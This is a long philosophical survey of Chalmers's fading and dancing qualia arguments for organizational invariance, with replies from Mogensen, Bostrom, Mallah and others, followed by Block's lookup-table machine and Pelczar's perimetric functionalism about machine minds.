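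Mogensen is less impressed by a 2024 attempt by Sebastián and Martínez to derive a sudden loss from a differential equation. They suppose that the vividness of experience, H, changes over time according to dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵, where L is the number of active neurons on some suitable scale. As L falls from 0 to −1/4, the stable level of vividness drops only from 1 to about 0.71. Below −1/4 the only stable level is zero, so losing one more neuron can make a fairly vivid experience decline to nothing. But H still falls continuously, and we cannot work out from the equation alone whether the decline is fast or slow in any ordinary sense. Mogensen also sees no positive reason to think that vividness follows this equation.

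### Can consciousness be indeterminate?

Mogensen's main response assumes that consciousness has borderline cases. He names Chalmers, Searle, Colin McGinn and Michael Tye among the many philosophers who have the intuition that it does not. They would say that however faint an experience is, either there is something it is like to have it or there is not. Mogensen replies that few people have argued explicitly for this view, and that the arguments face serious difficulties.

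He also appeals to evolution. Humans descend from single-celled organisms through small changes over billions of years, and he finds it incredible that a sharp line separates the conscious creatures in that history from the rest. If there is no sharp line and there are no borderline cases, then either every creature in that history was conscious or consciousness does not exist. The term "brain activity" is also obviously vague, so anyone who thinks consciousness is brain activity has good reason to expect borderline cases. Insisting on a sharp boundary comes close to assuming that biological theories of consciousness are false.

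That is a fair answer to a critic who has only the intuition. But the evolutionary argument most naturally supports borderline cases among creatures whose experience, if they have any, is very simple. Mogensen needs a stranger borderline case at step 50, where the only candidates are the full experience of a basketball game, with colors, noise and a headache, and no experience at all.

### Replacing the visual neurons first

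Mogensen needs his other assumption to exclude anything in between. Suppose the surgeons begin by replacing all the neurons that encode visual information, and only those. A biological theorist might expect the subject to still hear the crowd and feel the headache but see nothing, while continuing to praise the bright uniforms. That subject would be conscious but badly mistaken, so Chalmers's argument would work again.

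Mogensen avoids this result by assuming what he calls neural holism. On this view, the activity that encodes the sound of the crowd is conscious only as part of a brain-wide pattern that ties together everything the subject is experiencing, so the experience is present or absent as a whole. If the visual neurons make up a quarter of the brain, the surgeons finish replacing them at step 25. At that point the brain-wide pattern is still brain activity on all 40 cut-offs, and the subject sees the uniforms as vividly as ever with no biological visual neurons left. If the visual neurons make up half the brain, it is indeterminate whether the subject sees, hears or feels anything once they are all replaced. Mogensen says blindness caused by damage to the visual cortex is different because the brain-wide pattern then carries no visual information, whereas in the operation the chips still supply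 it.

This gives silicon a larger role in the biological theory than one might expect. At step 25 the chips help produce visual experience, provided that enough neurons remain elsewhere. Someone who began by believing that silicon is the wrong material must now say that it is wrong only when it replaces too many neurons. The comparison with the statue makes this less strange, since a bronze statue with a gold thumb is still a bronze statue.

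Chalmers himself accepts holism about experience, with some caveats, and has defended it with Tim Bayne. Holism would explain why everything a person experiences at one moment belongs to a single overall experience. It also fits the theory that conscious states involve information shared across the whole brain. Victor Lamme's theory counts against holism, because it allows activity confined to areas at the back of the brain to produce visual experience. Block, whom Mogensen considers the leading defender of a biological theory today, accepts a view much like Lamme's, so he cannot easily use Mogensen's response.

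However, rejecting holism for Lamme's reasons does not help Chalmers much. If local activity can be conscious by itself, some experiences may never become available for introspective report, and even healthy people may be wrong about what they experience. Chalmers would then lose the premise that makes Joe seem impossible.

In a 2024 working paper, Mogensen called the need for holism the greatest weakness of his response. He was confident that consciousness has vague boundaries, but said he wavered on whether holism was believable. In the published article, he calls both assumptions plausible but concedes that a critic can reject holism without begging the question against biological theories.

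### Less of the same experience

Joe's red also does not turn pink under an older proposal. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that experience can decrease in quantity while its quality stays the same. If two identical brains are in the same severe pain, he says, there are two pains. Neither hurts more than it would alone, but there is more pain in total, so he thinks it would be wrong to copy a suffering brain.

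Bostrom then argues that the quantity of experience can be a fraction. He assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and imagines building one from gates that each give the correct output with a probability of 0.99. On one run, every gate happens to give the correct output. We can make the gates less and less reliable until their outputs are random and the machine matches the program by coincidence, without running it. Bostrom finds it implausible that the whole experience vanishes at one exact degree of unreliability. He argues that it also couldn't disappear bit by bit, since every part depends on equally unreliable gates. He concludes that the amount of experience falls smoothly, so a system might have, for example, 0.85 of a mind.

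If replacement works in this way, Joe sees the same bright red as the original person and is right about it, but there is less of that experience. At step 50, Mogensen would say it is half true that there is an experience, while Bostrom could say it is wholly true that there is half an experience. Mogensen remarks in the working paper that "someone is in pain" is presumably no truer when two people are in pain than when one is.

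Mogensen objects that Bostrom has not said what happens at the end of the series. If a fall in quantity always preserves quality, then Robot is conscious and Chalmers was right. If quality stays the same until the final step and then vanishes, experience stops suddenly, and Bostrom has not challenged Chalmers's argument against that. The second part of this objection seems hasty. If each of the 100 steps removes one-hundredth of the experience, the last step removes no more than any other, and the laws of nature need not include a jump.

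The machines in Bostrom's series differ in functional organization, because a gate that gives the right output with probability 0.99 follows a different rule from one that always gives it. The chips in Chalmers's series follow the same rules as the neurons they replace, so even if unreliable computers have fractional minds, that gives us no reason to expect the quantity of experience to fall when only the material changes. But Bostrom needs only the possibility that it falls, since he aims to undermine one argument for organizational invariance and allows that the principle may be plausible on other grounds.

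### Taking neurons out and putting nothing in

Mogensen and Bostrom both try to avoid the conclusion that Joe is mistaken. Mallah, in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, argues that people could make such mistakes even without any silicon. In his "partial brain" case, surgeons remove neurons without replacing them. At the cut edges, they feed the remaining tissue exactly the signals the missing neurons would have sent, either by predicting them or by extreme luck, so every remaining neuron fires as it would have in the whole brain.

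Consciousness cannot survive this unchanged. At some point the parts responsible for color vision are gone. Near the end only a scrap of tissue is left, too simple for any thought, and then none remains. Mallah thinks a sudden loss is as implausible here as in the usual story, so he infers that consciousness becomes more and more partial. But the subject can never make a mental note of the change, because the remaining tissue does what it would have done anyway.

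Next, Mallah fills the gaps with devices that supply the same signals but, by stipulation, cannot support experience. The surviving tissue is unchanged, so it has the same partial consciousness as before. Apart from the stipulation, this is the operation Chalmers describes. Mallah concludes that replacement arguments cannot rule out that silicon chips are such devices.

Chalmers could answer that a person with no visual cortex and a feed of prepared signals is impaired, even if the person talks sensibly, because the feed would be wrong if the players unexpectedly changed their shirts. The devices that fill the gaps respond correctly to everything, so they don't have this defect. But Mallah has only stipulated that they are inert, and the two sides disagree about whether anything inert could do a neuron's work.

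Still, the partial brain weakens one reason for trusting Joe's judgments, the assumption that introspection must be accurate as long as every neuron involved in it fires normally. In Mallah's case, the surviving neurons fire normally, yet there is less experience than before.

Gradually replacing something while preserving its form does not by itself show that any particular property survives. If Aristotle's admirers replace a bronze statue with gold bit by bit, they can preserve its shape at every step, but the statue will no longer be bronze. Deciding whether consciousness is more like the shape or the bronze requires a further premise. The replacement arguments rely on the premise that a clear-headed subject could tell by introspection if their experience changed.

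That premise can also lead to conclusions that defenders of organizational invariance would not want. Mallah discusses a version by Mark Bishop in which each new part merely plays back a fixed series of outputs, which are correct only for the inputs that actually occur. The subject again notices nothing, so the same reasoning would make a brain built from recordings conscious. That conclusion contradicts theories on which a conscious system must also be able to respond correctly to inputs it never receives. Chalmers can reply that the recordings destroy the brain's functional organization, and that a subject who depends on them is therefore impaired. But he would then be defining impairment by functional organization again, which Block objected to in Joe's case.

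## Could the kind of experience change without being noticed?

Even if the fading qualia argument succeeds, it shows only that a silicon isomorph has experiences. The isomorph might still see blue where the original person saw red. Sydney Shoemaker and Terence Horgan argued in the early 1980s that such inverted qualia are possible, and Chalmers concedes that the fading qualia argument does not address this possibility.

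Suppose a series of replacements leads from a person who sees red to an isomorph who sees blue, by way of various purples. The system halfway along sees purple and calls it "red". Unlike Joe, it is right when it claims to see a dozen shades or calls a color intense. Its word "red" goes with a different experience from ours, but anyone who takes inverted qualia seriously has already accepted that about the isomorph at the end. Chalmers therefore needs a second argument, which he calls "dancing qualia".

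### The switch

Chalmers again imagines a series of systems between himself, seeing red, and an isomorph that sees blue, but he considers only those whose brains are 10 percent silicon, 20 percent silicon, and so on. He says that ten unnoticeable steps could not lead from red to blue, so at least one pair of neighbors must have noticeably different experiences. These two systems differ only in one-tenth of the brain, which is neurons in one and silicon in the other. For illustration, he supposes that he is the first of the pair and that the second, Bill, sees blue.

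Surgeons now install a copy of Bill's silicon circuit in the head of the man who sees red, as a backup to the neural circuit that does the same job. Both circuits receive signals from the rest of his brain, so their states match, but only one sends signals back at a time. A switch determines which. While the neural circuit is sending signals, he presumably still sees red, because the backup has almost no effect on his thinking. When someone flips the switch, he becomes the same system as Bill, apart from neural tissue that no longer sends signals to the rest of his brain, so he should see blue. If the surgeons flip the switch back and forth, the apple on his desk should alternate between looking red and looking blue to him.

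Yet he will notice nothing. The rest of his brain gets the same signals whichever circuit is active, so he does not flinch, hesitate or say that anything is odd. As with Searle's patient, no process in his head could correspond to a new belief that the colors are changing. Chalmers finds it absurd that such a striking change could escape someone who is thinking clearly and looking straight at the apple, and concludes that isomorphs do not differ in the kind of experience they have. *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) points out that integrated information theory is in trouble if Chalmers is right, because the theory is committed to a possibility that his argument rules out.

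The switch also provides a new argument against absent qualia. In a series of systems that runs from vivid experience to none, some neighboring pair must differ noticeably, and a switch between them would make experience alternate between vivid and tepid. In 1995 Chalmers called this "an order of magnitude more difficult to accept" than Joe's case, because the change is so sudden.

He adds that if someone performed the experiment on him, which is possible in principle, he would report a constant shade of red and become even more convinced of his view. But his opponents predict the same report, so, as with Joe, it would not be evidence for either side.

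### Can red become blue in ten unnoticeable steps?

If one unit is the smallest noticeable difference between two colors, ten steps of less than one unit each cover less than ten units in total, whatever route they take. Red and blue are surely at least ten units apart, because people can distinguish far more than ten shades between them. So at least one of the ten steps from red to blue must be noticeable. An abrupt jump from red to blue somewhere in the series would only make the noticeable step easier to find.

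The reasoning fails for colors that are close together. Chalmers gives the example of a dark red and a slightly darker one, with nine shades in between, where nobody can tell neighboring shades apart. A change of material might shift experience from one red to the other in steps too small to notice. He thinks it would be arbitrary for nature to allow small inversions but forbid large ones, and that differences this slight would hardly matter.

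He cannot avoid the problem by making the steps much bigger. If the switch exchanged half the brain, it might create a new person, who could not be expected to notice a change. He thinks the limit for each step might be 20 or 25 percent of the brain. However, if color experience depends mainly on a small area of the visual cortex, a single small replacement could produce the whole inversion.

The arithmetic shows that there is a noticeable pair, but it might be the pair at 60 and 70 percent. The person with the switch would then already have a mostly silicon brain, and anyone who doubts Joe's introspection, as Schwitzgebel does, will doubt this person's too. This is a problem if experience depends on a pattern of activity across the whole brain, as Mogensen supposes, but not if a small patch of cortex determines color experience, because the subject can then be human in every other respect.

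Vagueness helps the critic less here than it did with fading. Take the earlier example of 100 steps, with 40 admissible cut-offs between steps 30 and 70, and suppose that the cut-offs now separate red from blue. The borderline range divides into four blocks of ten steps, each with ten cut-offs and its own switch. No single switch definitely makes the colors alternate, but on every admissible cut-off one of the four does, and the person who has that switch is conscious both before and after it is flipped. Being conscious at both times also distinguishes the case, as Mogensen notes, from the possible gaps between frames of ordinary experience.

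Switching circuits cannot test every possible difference between isomorphs. A circuit from a much slower system would not work in a normal brain, although a speeded-up version could. Switching also cannot change a person's past. If a man born in the Southern Hemisphere saw green where his physical duplicate from the North saw red, exchanging their circuits would not show why. Chalmers thinks it is coherent that experience could depend on speed or history, but sees little reason to believe that it depends on either.

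### Are our colors changing already?

Chalmers also argues that if dancing qualia were possible, they might be happening to all of us. A neuron's molecules move and its atomic makeup changes while the cell keeps functioning in the same way. Evolution has presumably kept that function stable because survival depends on it, but there was no selection pressure to stabilize details that don't affect function. If the look of red depended on such details, it might be changing from moment to moment without anyone noticing. We normally dismiss this possibility because we assume we would notice, but anyone who accepts dancing qualia has given up that assumption.

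This is a serious difficulty for a theory on which experience varies with every molecular detail. It is less of a problem for most biological theories, because a neuron that replaces a worn-out protein with another of the same type is still a neuron. Chalmers says the only principled place to draw a line is the functional level. Someone who thinks consciousness is a kind of brain activity will reply that the line between living neural tissue and silicon is principled too.

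The biological theorist faces a problem about evidence, though. Suppose the chemistry of neurons differs slightly between a child and an adult, or between two adults, in ways that do not affect function. The theorist has to say whether red looks different to them, but nobody can check by asking, because everyone will give the same answers. The theorist therefore has to decide on other grounds which differences in material affect experience.

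### A change of experience or an experience of change?

In *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) claim that the argument rests on an equivocation. They agree that it would be very implausible for someone to experience dancing colors and report nothing, but they deny that the switch would produce such a person.

They call the subject CarboBob when his original visual cortex is connected and SiliBob when the silicon copy is. When the switch flips, the experience changes from CarboBob's red to SiliBob's blue, but it does not follow that either system experiences the change. They suspect that Chalmers overlooks this distinction because he writes of colors dancing before an "inner eye", as if the rest of the brain were watching what the visual cortex displays. They ask only whether the newly connected system experiences any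 change. They do not insist that CarboBob and SiliBob are two people, since they think the case gives no neutral way to count.

To notice the change, SiliBob would have to compare his present blue with the earlier red. But on Chalmers's own view, experiences are not physical states, so the brain cannot store the red itself. Van Heuveln and colleagues propose that the brain reconstructs a past experience by reactivating some of the mechanisms involved in the original one. SiliBob's mechanisms are silicon and produce blue, so he both sees the apple as blue and remembers it as blue. When the switch flips back, CarboBob sees and remembers it as red.

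They support this with a more drastic case, in which each flip instantly creates a whole new brain of the other material and destroys the old one. The new brain would be in the same state if the old one had never existed, so it is hard to see how its owner could experience the difference between them. The same reasoning applies to the original switch. Any experience of change would have to go with some physical state of SiliBob, but his state is the same as if the silicon cortex had been connected all along, when there would be no change to notice.

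In *Responses to articles on my work*, Chalmers lists the paper among those he "may or may not respond to". He could answer the charge of equivocation fairly well by saying that his argument never required anyone to experience the change. He finds it absurd that experience could change without the subject noticing, but his critics have explained why the subject wouldn't notice.

Their explanation still weakens his argument, because it makes the subject's mistake smaller. Joe is wrong about what he is experiencing now, while SiliBob is wrong only about how the apple looked a moment ago. SiliBob is right that his present experience matches the one he remembers. Healthy people often misremember things, though seldom something this vivid only a second later.

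However, the explanation depends on two assumptions about memory. The first is that the replaced circuit also produces the remembered color. If another part of the brain did so, SiliBob would remember red while seeing blue, judge that they were the same, and so be wrong about his present experience. The second is that people can experience a change only by remembering what came before. When a traffic light turns from red to green, we seem to simply see it change. If such an experience depends on a short stretch of brain activity rather than the brain's state at an instant, a stretch that includes the flip differs physically from any stretch in a brain that has always had a silicon cortex.

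A defender of Chalmers could also change the case so that it doesn't depend on memory. Suppose the surgeons replace only the circuits that handle the left half of the visual field. If experienced color depends on what those circuits are made of, the left half of the apple looks blue and the right half looks red, but the subject calls the whole apple red. That is as strange as Joe's mistake, but the same replies apply. A critic can say that introspection would not detect a difference that leaves its incoming signals unchanged, and a holist can deny that two halves of one experience could differ in this way.

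### Would the subject notice a flicker?

Chalmers's claim that the subject notices nothing assumes that both circuits behave identically. Aides points out in *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia* that their behavior might differ if the brain is partly random. Two circuits with the same organization and inputs could then drift into different states. Each would produce a normal series of outputs, but alternating between them might produce a series that neither could produce alone.

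Aides compares this to a program that uses chance to generate abstract videos. Two runs from the same starting point give slightly different videos, and a viewer might find nothing wrong with either. A third video that alternates between frames from the two may look obviously wrong. Aides admits that the visual noise people see with their eyes closed already seems jumpy in this way, so the subject might not notice the switching. But he thinks Chalmers cannot rule out that the subject would notice.

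The surgeons could prevent the mismatch by copying the active circuit's state into the idle one just before each flip. Even without that precaution, Aides's point does not help someone who believes in inverted qualia. The states of two circuits made of ordinary neurons would also diverge, and switching between them would cause the same flicker. The subject would notice the jump between states but not that red had become blue.

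### Change blindness

People miss large changes more often than they expect. In change blindness experiments, viewers often fail to notice a major change in a picture that flickers off and on. Some people don't notice when someone else replaces the person they're talking to during a brief interruption.

Frankish (2025), in *Consciousness is not what it seems*, takes such findings to show that we have false beliefs about our own visual experience. We think we see a whole scene in rich detail, but only a small area at the center of our gaze is detailed. If you fix your eyes on one point while someone holds up objects at the edge of your visual field, you will find it hard to identify them or name their colors. Our eyes dart around collecting details as we need them, and we mistakenly think we already have the details we could get by looking.

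If Frankish is right, healthy people can be badly wrong about how rich their experience is, which is a problem for both of Chalmers's arguments. But this doesn't show that large changes in *experience* go unnoticed. If a viewer never experienced a detail of the picture, altering it need not have changed the experience. Viewers also tend to miss changes to things they are not attending to, whereas Chalmers's subject is staring at the apple. Chalmers accepts that an inversion at the unattended edge of the visual field might go unnoticed, but he finds it odd to suppose that the color would flip back whenever someone attended to it.

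The usual explanation of change blindness weakens Chalmers's premise more. A change normally produces a brief signal at one place in the visual field, which draws attention there. When a flicker or an interruption hides that signal, people often miss the change. Chalmers's switch creates no such signal, so this explanation suggests that the subject would miss the change, whatever happened to the colors. Chalmers can reply that viewers in the experiments could find the change if they knew where to look, whereas his subject could not, however hard he tried. That makes the dancing case stranger, but all our experience of noticing changes comes from cases in which the signals changed too.

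*The Causal Topography of Cognition* (2012) objects that the argument is circular. A solar system and a computer simulation of it may have the same causal organization, although only the solar system contains moving planets. The essay suggests that feeling might also be present in one system and absent from its isomorph, but that only the subject could tell, whereas anyone can see whether there are planets. Chalmers would say that the subject could not tell either, because telling would require a change in processing. That seems right, but it does not show that the two systems have the same experience. He still needs the premise that a large change in experience would be noticeable.

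### What is left of sameness in kind?

Chalmers later ranked the fading argument above the dancing one, a view Mogensen traces to a 2010 work. The point about memory is one good reason to agree, because Joe is mistaken about his present experience, while SiliBob may be mistaken only about the past.

But the ranking affects how strong a version of the principle of organizational invariance is justified. Someone persuaded only by the fading argument should conclude that a silicon isomorph is conscious, with experiences about as intense and as finely differentiated as the original person's, but has no reason yet to think that red looks the same to it. A change in how red looks would not undermine the yes doctor hypothesis, because a patient whose red turned to blue, and whose memories of red changed to match, would notice no difference.

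Simplicity still favors the full principle. If organization determines whether a system is conscious, how vivid its colors are and how similar each color looks to every other, it would be odd for the material to determine only which color is which. But people who believe in inverted qualia may find this division natural, since they can say that organization determines the relations among experiences while the material determines what the experiences are like in themselves.

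## How coarse may the preserved description be?

Chalmers's principle requires a level of description fine enough to determine behavioral dispositions. He illustrates it with neurons, but the principle does not mention them, and he allows that a coarser level might qualify. He does not say how much coarser, and the requirement sets almost no limit on how coarse the description may be.

The coarsest description of a brain treats it as a single component that receives and sends nerve signals. The component has a huge number of states, and a rule gives the next state and the outgoing signals for every combination of state and input. This description meets Chalmers's definition of a functional organization, with just one component, and it specifies what the person would do in any circumstances. Read literally, then, the principle implies that any device that responds to nerve signals as a brain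 does has that brain's experiences, whatever happens inside it.

Chalmers does not want this result, so he asks elsewhere for a level that captures how behavior is caused, but more than one level does that. Describing the brain as two interacting hemispheres partly explains how behavior is caused, and so does describing it as a thousand regions. The choice matters greatly for the operation because, if the coarsest description is enough, a surgeon could ignore the wiring inside the brain and install anything that gave the right responses.

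### Four positions

Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, arranges the main views by how much a replacement must share with a human brain.

| Position | What the replacement must preserve | Holders |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviorism | The body's behavioral dispositions | Blake Lemoine; earlier, Wittgenstein and Gilbert Ryle |
| Input-output functionalism | The way the brain's outputs depend on its inputs | David Lewis, David Armstrong, Pelczar |
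| Mainstream functionalism | The organization of the whole brain at the level of neurons | Hilary Putnam, William Lycan, Chalmers |
| Organicism | That organization, carried out by living tissue | Ned Block |

Lemoine is the Google engineer who said in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, arguing that he knew a person when he talked to one. Pelczar considers the third position dominant today.

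Behaviorists and input-output functionalists disagree about people who cannot move. For example, a brain kept alive in a vat has no bodily dispositions, so a strict behaviorist has to say it has no mind. An input-output functionalist can say it has one, because its outgoing signals still depend on its incoming signals in the usual way.

The first three positions also differ in where they draw a boundary inside which the details don't matter. Behaviorists draw it around the body, input-output functionalists around the brain, and mainstream functionalists around each neuron.

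### Block's lookup table

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) presents the standard objection to drawing the boundary so far out. It describes a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. Only finitely many strings of sentences fit in that time, so a large team of programmers could in principle list every string that reads as a conversation in which one party replies sensibly. They might choose the replies that Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would give. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the person's next remark, it looks for strings that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

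The machine always replies sensibly, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". Any wit in its answers belongs to the programmers who thought of them. He compares it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's play is brilliant, but we can't judge his intelligence from his moves.

Block then extends the machine to a whole body. If sense organs rounded off their inputs finely enough, the rounding would make no difference to behavior, and only finitely many series of stimuli would be possible in a given time. A robot could then look up every movement. Philosophers call this robot Blockhead.

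Such tables grow very quickly. A device with 10 inputs, each on or off, can receive 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different patterns at each step. Over 20 steps there are 1,024²⁰ possible histories, which is 2²⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. If the right response at the last step can depend on everything that came before, the table needs an entry for each history. Even the pulse counter, with its single input, would need a table covering 2²⁰ histories, about a million, for 20 steps. The counter itself needs only three units and keeps working after the twentieth step. For an hour of conversation, Block calculates 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe.

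Block thinks the machine's size does not matter, because his opponents were making a claim about what intelligence is, and a machine that is merely logically possible can refute such a claim. He concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He denies that this is prejudice in favor of human brains. He accepts that Martians whose minds worked on quite different principles could be intelligent, and he rules out only certain kinds of processing, such as looking everything up. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine lacks intelligence because of the nature of its linguistic behavior, not its internal processes.

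Block's argument is about intelligence, so applying it to consciousness takes some care. Organizational invariance is a claim about what the laws of nature allow, so if those laws rule out a lookup table for a human life, the table cannot be an exception to the principle, however loosely we read it. Block does suggest that his machine could exist if matter somewhere were infinitely divisible. But a critic of the loose reading does not need the table. The counter and the shift register show that small, buildable devices can behave identically with different internal organization, and nothing suggests that larger devices cannot.

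### Pelczar's case for the surface

Pelczar accepts that Blockhead is possible in the relevant sense and concludes that it would have a mind like ours. In his version, surgeons replace the brain with a computer that is linked to the body by radio and runs a huge set of spreadsheets. Each sheet has three columns, which list the possible states of the sense organs, the muscular response to each state, and the number of the sheet to open next. Because the active sheet changes, the same sight can produce a different response later, so Blockhead can learn.

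Pelczar calls his view perimetric functionalism. A brain's operational surface consists of the elements that directly receive signals from outside the brain and those that directly send signals out. Its perimetric properties are the states of these elements at various times, together with the probabilities that the output elements will be in certain states given earlier states of the input elements. In a living brain the input elements also receive signals from deeper inside, so he counts only the part of their state caused by signals from outside. He says that beliefs, desires and other cognitive properties simply are perimetric properties.

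Pelczar defines these properties without mentioning behavior to avoid a problem with Armstrong's view that a mental state is one apt to cause a certain sort of behavior. Suppose surgeons disconnect a sane man's brain and reconnect it so that his body acts insanely. His brain has not changed, so it always had the power to cause that behavior, and Armstrong's definition implies that he was always insane. Lewis avoided this by classifying a brain state by what it normally does in the subject's population. But on Lewis's account, a paralyzed person who formed by chance from loose atoms, with a brain exactly like yours, would have no beliefs, because there would be no population to set the norm. On Pelczar's view, this person believes whatever you believe.

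He gives two arguments for identifying thought with what happens at the surface. According to the first, our beliefs and desires are typically the direct causes of the behavior we take as evidence for them. The brain's input-output properties are the direct causes of that behavior, so they are our beliefs and desires. According to the second, natural selection favored brains mainly for intelligence, memory and other cognitive traits, and it also favored them mainly for making bodies behave in advantageous ways. A brain affects behavior only through its input-output properties, so the cognitive traits must be input-output properties.

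The first argument depends heavily on the word "direct". Block recalls Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach's objection to behaviorism, that someone who wants an ice cream cone will take it only if they recognize it as one and don't mind owing a favor in return. A desire leads to action by combining with other mental states, and in a human brain that happens well below the surface. The evolutionary argument has a similar gap. Selection shaped wings for the lift they produce, but a wing is not lift, and "memory" might likewise name the mechanism rather than its effect on behavior. Pelczar concedes that a critic could identify cognition with the internal properties that support the surface, but he thinks the critic must explain why those properties are necessary.

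### What could be missing from Blockhead?

David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson say that Blockhead lacks the right causal links between earlier and later states, because nearly everything about it was written down in advance. Pelczar answers that its later responses do depend on its earlier states, which determine the active sheet. He also argues that it doesn't matter that someone wrote the sheets beforehand. You would still have a mind if a demon had written down every possible state of your brain before you were born, even if the demon pushed your brain from each state to the next by consulting its notebook.

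That seems right about the writing, but the demon's notebook describes billions of neurons, and even with the demon's help, each neuron's state depends on the earlier states of others, whereas Blockhead has one active sheet and nothing else that changes, apart from its inputs and outputs. The demon example therefore gives no reason to think a mind could do without interacting parts.

The same difference affects Pelczar's account of reasoning. When someone infers from a rooster's crowing that the sun is about to rise, the conclusion depends on two other beliefs, that the rooster is crowing and that crowing means sunrise is near. Pelczar says that Blockhead meets this condition, because its input-output states depend on one another as ours do. He suggests that the dependence might be a high probability of believing the conclusion, given belief in the premises. But all of Blockhead's beliefs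 at a given moment correspond to a single sheet number. The two premises don't correspond to separate parts of the machine, so they cannot combine to produce the conclusion. It is open to dispute whether inference requires them to combine in this way, but a mainstream functionalist has a natural reason to think it does.

Pelczar is more convincing about efficiency. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avoid searches that grow exponentially, as Blockhead's does. Pelczar replies that an inefficient brain is still a brain, just as warm-blooded animals still keep a workable body temperature even though they use more energy than cold-blooded ones to do it. Thought also has no obvious minimum efficiency, and beings with more efficient brains than ours would be wrong to conclude that we don't think. Pelczar gives Jens Kipper, who ties intelligence to data compression,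 the same answer, since compression is valuable only because it saves resources.

He also considers two stranger cases. In one, surgeons find a part of your brain that is in one state when you believe something and in another when you disbelieve it. They switch its state and alter its connections so that the rest of the brain is unaffected. Pelczar says your belief does not change. He compares the part to a dowel attached to a magnet. Turning the dowel produces an electrical field only because it spins the magnet, so turning it after it has come loose produces no field. He adds that if you privately felt you had changed your mind, introspection might be misreading the altered part. He can offer this explanation only as a concession to his opponents, because on his own theory a belief that makes no difference at the brain's surface cannot exist.

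In the other case, your brain sits inside a larger device whose outer surface works exactly like the surface of Jackie Chan's brain. Perimetric functionalism seems to imply that you now know Chinese. Pelczar answers that there are two thinkers, one inside the other. You keep your usual beliefs, many of them now false, and the outer thinker has Jackie Chan's beliefs.

### From thought to experience

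None of this yet concerns consciousness, which Pelczar does not think is a physical property. He holds that the laws of nature tie consciousness to perimetric properties, and he argues for this by adapting Chalmers's thought experiment about a switch between two circuits. In Pelczar's version, a character called Blocky has a brain like yours, except that a spreadsheet workbook replaces his visual cortex and sends the rest of his brain exactly the signals that a natural cortex would send. A switch exchanges his workbook for your visual cortex.

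If colors looked different to Blocky, or if he saw nothing, each flip of the switch would change his visual experience dramatically. Yet his perimetric properties would stay the same, so on Pelczar's theory his beliefs would too, including his belief that his experience is stable. Pelczar thinks that a sane, sober person could not be so wrong. Blocky must therefore have had the same visual experience as you from the start. Pelczar extends this to every kind of experience and concludes that Blockhead's would be indistinguishable from a human being's. He infers that a conscious machine would only need to resemble the human brain suitably in its inputs and outputs, so such machines may be closer than most experts think.

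Chalmers supported the premise about beliefs by saying that an unchanged organization leaves "no room" for new beliefs. Pelczar finds this argument too weak and relies on his own theory of belief. He hardly needs that theory in Blocky's case, though, because everything outside Blocky's visual cortex is ordinary brain tissue receiving its ordinary signals. A mainstream functionalist should therefore also expect Blocky's judgments about his experience to stay the same.

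Switching could not take Pelczar as far as Blockhead, whose brain is a single workbook. Surgeons could replace the other areas of Blocky's brain, each with its own workbook, and use a switch to test each step. The result would be a brain of several linked workbooks, which still has parts that affect one another. To get Blockhead, the surgeons would have to merge all the workbooks into one. But Chalmers limits each switch to 20 or 25 percent of the brain, to avoid creating a new person, so Pelczar could get only as far as a brain of four or five workbooks.

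### Ever larger blocks

The fading argument doesn't have this limit, because it compares a series of subjects and doesn't require any of them to notice a switch. It is therefore a better test of whether the replacement arguments support more than Chalmers wants.

Some descriptions of the operation do not mention neurons. In *What Is a Mind?*, Zuboff imagines replacing a chunk of the brain with a gadget of wires and transistors that keeps the same causal relationship with the rest of the brain. He says we can know from this alone, without considering the gadget's internal structure, that the person will behave, speak and think as before. Chalmers replaces each neuron with a chip, but he too requires only that each chip have the right input-output function, which in effect makes him an input-output functionalist about single neurons.

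We can apply the same treatment to larger and larger pieces. First, surgeons replace every pair of neighboring neurons with a device that matches only the signals the pair exchanges with everything else. Next they replace groups of four, then eight. After 37 doublings, a single device replaces all hundred billion neurons and matches only the inputs and outputs of the whole brain. Unlike the recordings that Bishop imagined, every device responds correctly to all possible inputs, including those that never arrive, so the subject's behavior never changes.

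If the final device has no experiences, experience must either stop suddenly or fade. If it fades, someone in the middle of the series seems to be as badly mistaken as Joe. A defender of the neuron level needs to explain why these outcomes are less absurd here than when chips replace neurons one by one. That explanation depends on how large the blocks have become.

At the first step, the defender can correctly point out that the two-neuron devices have destroyed the organization at the level of neurons, so organizational invariance no longer applies, but this gives no reason to think that experience has changed. Nor can the defender call the subject impaired just because the old organization is gone, since the dispute is about whether that organization matters. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers argues against people who think that consciousness requires living cells. He calls this requirement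 an arbitrary "X-factor" that complicates the laws of nature and explains nothing. Requiring particular wiring inside a pair of neurons looks just as arbitrary if the wiring makes no difference outside the pair. Proponents of integrated information theory can object even at this step, because the theory assigns different structures to circuits that do the same job, but they must then accept that experience can change unnoticed.

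Once a block covers the visual cortex, the subject is much like Blocky. The rest of the brain receives the usual signals and still attends, compares and judges. In the same book, Chalmers ties experience to the direct availability of information for controlling behavior, including speech. A device that sends on the same signals makes the same information available. So it is hard to see how he could deny that Blocky sees normally without giving up the premise about introspection that his own arguments depend on.

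The objection becomes much stronger once a single device takes over the mechanisms of judgment. Joe is a problem for Chalmers's opponents because he still thinks clearly. Each step by which the original person reached the judgment "that red is bright" also happens in Joe, in neurons or in chips. When one device replaces a very large block of the brain, those steps may no longer happen, leaving only their effects on speech and movement. Chalmers's "no room" reply does not help here, because the organization has changed, and a subject could lose old beliefs as easily as neurons and connections. If judging is a process involving several interacting parts, judgment and experience can disappear together, as they do when someone falls asleep, even though in this case the body goes on talking sensibly. The series then need not include anyone who thinks clearly but is badly wrong about their own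 experience.

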